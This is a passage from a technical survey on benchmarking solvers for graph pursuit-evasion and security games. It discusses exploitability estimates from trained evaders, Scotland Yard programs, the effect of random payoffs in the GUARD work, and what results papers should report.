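Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing the sum of $-\ln(1 - p_c(v))$, which is an ordinary shortest-path problem. A path through three nodes with a 10% risk each has a survival probability of 0.729, so a path through one node with a 20% risk is better, with a survival probability of 0.8.

When the units react, a best response has to take into account everything that affects their next moves, including their belief. Researchers therefore usually train a second network as the evader. Let $u(\sigma, e)$ be the probability that defender strategy $\sigma$ stops evader $e$, and let $V$ be the value of the game. For every evader,

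$$V - u(\sigma, e) \;\le\; V - \min_{e'} u(\sigma, e').$$

The right side is the defender's exploitability. A trained evader gives only the left side, which is a lower bound on it. If the evader does poorly, the defender's strategy may be good or the evader's training may have failed.

In some of the EPG tests, training clearly failed to find a best response to the network. Lu and colleagues trained evaders against their finished network for 20,000 games on each test map. On the Sagrada Família map, the network won 76% of its games against the trained evader, but only 66% against the evader that follows the distance table, which had not adapted to the network at all. Since optimal units always win there, the first result puts the network's exploitability at 0.24 or more and the second at 0.34 or more. The table's evader also did better than the trained one on five other maps, mostly by smaller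 margins.

In the R2PS tests, the trained evader was at least as strong as the table's evader on every map, and at Times Square it cut the units' success rate from 95% to 27%. This is probably because the table's evader plays as if the units could see it, so it keeps its distance but doesn't try to hide, while a trained evader can learn to stay out of sight. On half the maps, the units lost at least 69% of their games to the trained evader, and a better-trained one might win even more often, although Lu and colleagues call their strategies worst-case robust.

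PSRO has the same weakness inside its loop. Unlike the exact double oracle, it may stop when a better response exists but it has failed to learn one.

A defender trained against a few opponents can also fail against a new one. Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, trained two drones to catch a third among buildings that block their view. The pursuing drones won 80% of their games against the evader they had trained with, but only 3% against a new evader trained to beat them. The researchers then added a program that guesses which evader the drones are facing and switches to the matching strategy. This raised the drones' win rate against the new evader from 3% to 28%. But when the drones had started with the right strategy for that evader, the program lowered their win rate from 60% to 45%. *Orchestrating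 Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies the same problem of choosing among trained strategies during play.

### Combining small exact solutions with search

In *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) return to exact solutions for part of their method. They first solve the games in which one or two units chase a single evader on a given map. On their 151-node map of Atlanta, the game with two units has about 3.4 million positions, compared with about $10^{13}$ for five units.

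During play, a tree search looks a few moves ahead with the whole team. It tries moves suggested by the solutions to the small games, plus some shortest-path and random moves in case those are poor. Where the search stops, the program splits the team into groups of one or two and adds up the values of their small games. The sum is an estimate because it leaves out how the groups could help each other later.

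Kumar and colleagues tested the method on GraphChase's 7×7 grids, the Scotland Yard map and the map of Atlanta, where it outperformed the learned and rule-based strategies they compared it with. Both sides see everything in their game, but the worst-case score is calculated only against evaders who follow a fixed path. If a unit at a fork moves left or right at random and the evader arrives one turn later, an evader on a fixed path runs into the unit half the time, while one who looks first always takes the other branch. The score can therefore be too favourable to the defender even if the program checks every path.

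### Scotland Yard

In the board game Scotland Yard, detectives chase "Mr. X" through London for up to 24 rounds. Mr. X always sees the detectives, who see him only in certain rounds. In every round they learn whether he took a taxi, a bus or the underground. Like tracks, this clue depends on the evader's hidden move.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents one program that plays Scotland Yard, poker, chess and Go. Before each move, the program starts from what both players know and a belief about what each player knows privately. It builds a small game tree from there, improves the strategies in it with CFR, and extends the tree towards the moves that look most relevant. A network trained on games the program plays against itself estimates the values where the tree ends.

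The strongest earlier program, PimBot, guesses where Mr. X might be and searches from those positions. Student of Games won 55% of its games against it, using 400 simulations per search to PimBot's 10 million. PimBot played no better with 10 million simulations than with one million, so more computing time would probably not have closed the gap. This win rate is little evidence of how Student of Games would do against a best-responding opponent. Schmid and colleagues could measure this only on a very small map, where exploitability fell as they gave the program more training and more search.

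The program has to list every private situation that fits what both players know. In Scotland Yard this list is short, because the detectives are visible and the main unknown is where Mr. X is on a board of about 200 nodes. Mr. X also knows everything the detectives learn from each clue, because everyone sees which transport he used. In the track-leaving game, only the defender knows whether a unit has found tracks, so the list would have to include the possible histories of both players.

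## What a good score on these games shows

A good score can mean that a solver is good or that the test happens to suit it. Researchers can investigate this more easily with the track-leaving game than with many other games, because small versions have exact solutions to compare against.

Researchers can also adjust the difficulty in several ways. Extra turns make plans longer, extra edges give the players more choices at each step, and slow moves change what the defender can learn from a clean node. The hidden information comes from the evader's moves rather than from dealt cards, so the game tests something that poker does not. In 2014, no standard collection of zero-sum tree games existed, so Bošanský and colleagues chose a search game, phantom tic-tac-toe and poker because they differ in their payoffs, the source of the hidden information and the structure of the information sets.

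The border-patrol story explains the rules, but it is a weaker argument for using the game as a test. The payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 don't come from border data, so a good score isn't evidence that a real patrol would catch more people.

### Many instances, few graphs

Karwowski and Mańdziuk tested their sampling method on 30 search games, all on one graph. They combined five random draws of the evader's rewards with three game lengths and two rules about whether the evader may wait. The tests show how results vary with the rewards and the length, but they don't show the effect of changing the graph, which can matter a great deal, as it did for the double oracle on G1 and G2.

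The search game changes from paper to paper. Marchesi and colleagues call it a "common benchmark", but they removed a layer from an earlier paper's graph and didn't let the evader move directly between patrolled nodes.

The possibility that researchers may tune their methods to familiar games is a greater concern than the small number of nodes, since even these graphs can produce enormous game trees. The Warsaw group's *Publications* page lists 19 papers from 2015 to 2025, and several reuse the group's own game sets. A group that tries every new idea on the same games will tend to keep the ideas that suit those games. Testing the finished method on new graphs would show how much this matters.

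### Few evader plans, small supports

The evader has few plans, only 470 in the six-step general-sum game, which helps any solver that checks them one at a time.

Having few evader plans also guarantees that the defender has an optimal strategy with small support. If the evader has $m$ pure plans, the linear program for the defender's best commitment needs only $m$ constraints: one to make the probabilities add up to 1, and $m-1$ to make the chosen evader plan at least as good as each alternative. This program always has an optimal solution with at most $m$ positive probabilities. The defender therefore needs at most three plans in the three-lane game and at most 470 in the six-step game, even though it has millions to choose from in the latter. The same limit applies to zero-sum equilibria. The small supports that help the double oracle are therefore partly a result of the small number of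 evader plans.

Researchers can test how much a solver depends on having many irrelevant strategies to leave out by running it on a game with few of them, as Černý and colleagues did with FlipIt.

A method can also look worse on the search game than on other games. The signal-based commitment solver, for example, gained far more on random games.

### Why random payoffs can make commitment easy

Many solver tests draw payoffs at random. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, proved that this can make the leader's problem almost trivial.

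Their first theorem concerns a one-shot game in which each player has $n$ actions and every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the leader commits to one action, the follower chooses its own favourite response. That choice depends only on the follower's payoffs, so the leader's payoff is simply another random number. The leader can pick the best of $n$ such numbers, which on average is

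$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 100 actions, a single fixed action therefore earns the leader 0.99 on average, out of a possible 1.

Mixing can bring the leader's payoff even closer to 1. The best commitment falls short of 1 by order $\sqrt{\log n}/n^{3/2}$ on average, and the leader can achieve this order by mixing only about $\log n$ actions. The leader picks the outcome the follower likes best among those that give the leader almost 1. It plays the action for that outcome nearly all the time and divides the remaining probability among actions that make the desired response especially attractive to the follower.

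The constant in "about $\log n$" is large, however. The proof uses $200 \log n$ actions, and for $n$ below about 1,500 that is more than the whole game contains. Krever and colleagues didn't try to reduce the constant. The result for a single action has no such restriction.

Their second theorem covers security games. There are $T$ targets, divided into $k$ groups, and each of $R$ guards can cover one group, with $R < k$. An attack on a covered target gives both players 0. For uncovered targets, the attacker's gain is a random number between 0 and 1, and the defender's loss is another, independent one. With $\alpha$ for the ratio of the largest group's size to the smallest's, the defender's expected payoff is at least

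$$-c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{RT}} + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

for some constant $c$.

Suppose there are 100 targets and one guard, who can cover one target at a time. Without the guard, the attacker attacks its favourite target, and the defender loses 0.5 on average. With the guard, the defender can cover the most attractive targets just often enough to make the attacker prefer a slightly less attractive one. One guard is typically enough to steer the attacker to any of its top 14 targets. The defender chooses the one where it would lose the least, so its average loss falls to 1/15, or about 0.07.

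### Does this apply to the search game?

The defender benefits so much in this example because some targets are attractive to the attacker but almost worthless to the defender. If the defender lost 0.5 from every successful attack, the same guard would reduce its loss only to about 0.43.

The general-sum search game is closer to this second case. Only the evader's rewards are random, and the defender loses the same amount for every crossing, so the defender can't steer the evader to a harmless destination. In the three-lane game with unequal rewards, any single plan leaves a lane open and gives the defender −1, while the best commitment gives 0.46. The exact solutions of the Warsaw search games also mix about six plans on average, so random rewards haven't made these games trivial.

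The theorems are more relevant to tests on fully random games, such as those where the signal-based solver did very well. Even there, they only give reason for caution, because they cover one-shot games and not game trees.

### Games built from real data

Krever and colleagues also developed GUARD, open-source software that builds security games from public data. One game uses 3,183 location records from six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The software places the park on a 7×7 grid and groups the records into ten targets, counting about 530 records as one elephant. Rangers patrol from three bases. In the general-sum version, targets near the river are worth up to twice as much to poachers because escape is easier there.

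Another game uses the streets of Manhattan's Chinatown, with 23 pieces of infrastructure as targets and five police bases. Each target's value depends on its type and the nearby population, which is taken from census data. The attacker's and defender's values come from the same score, so a target that is valuable to the attacker is usually valuable to the defender too.

Krever and colleagues computed the best commitment for these games and for randomized versions of them. In the table, "support" is the number of coverage plans the defender mixes.

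| Game | Park, defender's payoff | Park, support | Chinatown, defender's payoff | Chinatown, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target per patrol, real values | −0.390 | 6 | −0.429 | 11 |
| One target per patrol, random values | −0.298 | 5.0 | −0.214 | 7.5 |
| Several targets per patrol, real values | −0.207 | 9 | −0.408 | 14 |
| Several targets, random values | −0.253 | 1.7 | −0.013 | 1 |
| Several targets, random values and patrols | −0.270 | 1.4 | −0.032 | 1 |
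| Several targets, fully random payoff table | −0.035 | 2 | −0.026 | 1.7 |

The versions that randomize only the target values are closest to the search game, although they also randomize the defender's values, which the search game keeps fixed. When patrols in Chinatown could cover several targets, randomizing only the values reduced the support from 14 to 1, almost eliminated the defender's loss, and cut the solution time from 838 seconds to 116. A small support doesn't always mean an easy win for the defender, however. In the park, the support shrank almost as much, but the defender did slightly worse than with real values.

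In zero-sum games, random payoffs can instead make the double oracle look worse than it would on a realistic patrol problem. The real park games had equilibrium supports only 40–70% as large as those of games with random payoff tables, and the double oracle usually solved them faster. But the attacker has few options here too. In one of the ready-made park games, the defender has 9,075 possible paths and the attacker only 12 actions, so an equilibrium needs at most 12 of those paths, and it uses seven. The zero-sum search game has fixed payoffs, so criticism of random payoffs doesn't apply to it.

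GUARD offers more realistic payoffs but doesn't test how a solver handles discoveries during play. Krever and colleagues chose the payoff weights for types of infrastructure by hand, such as 1.5 for a hospital and 0.85 for a utility pole. In the security games, the patrols find no tracks, and the attacker picks a target without having to cross the map. In some settings, the attacker can always strike a target that the patrols can't reach. A track-leaving game that used GUARD's target values as the evader's rewards would test a solver on both realistic payoffs and discoveries during play.

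### Comparing running times

Running times from different papers are hard to compare. Bošanský and colleagues used a 2.8 GHz desktop processor in 2014, while Karwowski and Mańdziuk used a 2.1 GHz server processor in 2019. The software for solving linear programs also changed between papers. So a twofold difference in running time between papers is weak evidence that one method is faster, as the rerun of the 2015 mixed-integer program showed.

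Černý and colleagues avoided this problem by running the old and new methods themselves and reporting the ratios of their running times and program sizes. Even this comparison is fair only if both methods solve the same game, and they don't if only one uses the restricted Warsaw encoding.

### Where to find the games

Standard software would help, but the main libraries don't include the track-leaving game. OpenSpiel, a widely used collection of games and learning algorithms, lists Leduc poker, phantom tic-tac-toe, Battleship and a laser-tag game in which players see only part of a grid, but no graph game with tracks (OpenSpiel, *Available games*). In June 2026 a volunteer proposed adding a chase game, in *games: add pursuit-evasion game* (aeyjeyaryan, 2026). It would not fill the gap, because it takes place on an open plane, the pursuer sees the evader, and the evader follows a fixed script.

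The *Catalog of games* in Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, contains mostly small examples from textbooks and papers. Gambit can also load many OpenSpiel games, so a track-leaving game added to OpenSpiel might be available in Gambit too.

For now, the most convenient source is the Warsaw group's *Game Repository*, which has downloadable definitions of its Search, Warehouse and FlipIt games. Their rules use the restricted encoding, so anyone who wants the full game has to add reactions to later discoveries. Other researchers still write their own versions. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026), for example, uses a chase on a square grid in which each player sees only its own position and some moves are randomly unavailable.

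### What to report

Until there is a shared set of games, a paper needs to give enough detail for others to reproduce its test. The table shows an example of that detail for the fastest run on G1 in 2014.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules | Graph G1, seven turns, slow moves allowed, payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 |
| Encoding | Full game tree with perfect recall |
| Size | 273,099 defender sequences and about 1,460 evader sequences |
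| Support | Not given, but the final restricted game had 692 defender and 193 evader sequences |
| Error | None, because the equilibrium is exact |
| Time | 21 seconds on one thread at 2.8 GHz |
| Memory | Limit of 10 GB, actual use not given |

The error reported for an approximate zero-sum solution should be its exploitability, with the definition stated. For a commitment, it should be the gap to the exact optimum, or to a proven upper bound if the optimum isn't available. Results for randomized methods should also include the number of runs, the average result and the best result.

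The payoff scale can make a poor strategy look good. Krever and colleagues deal with this in their zero-sum tests by setting the best single plan to 0 and the equilibrium to 1. The same scale works for commitments. With $U$ for the payoff of the strategy a solver found, $U_1$ for the best single plan and $U^*$ for the optimum, the score is

$$\frac{U - U_1}{U^* - U_1}.$$

In the three-lane game with unequal rewards, a commitment that earns the defender 1/3 scores 0.91. In a random game with 100 actions per player, a solver that finds only the best single action typically earns 0.99 out of 1 but scores 0 on this scale.
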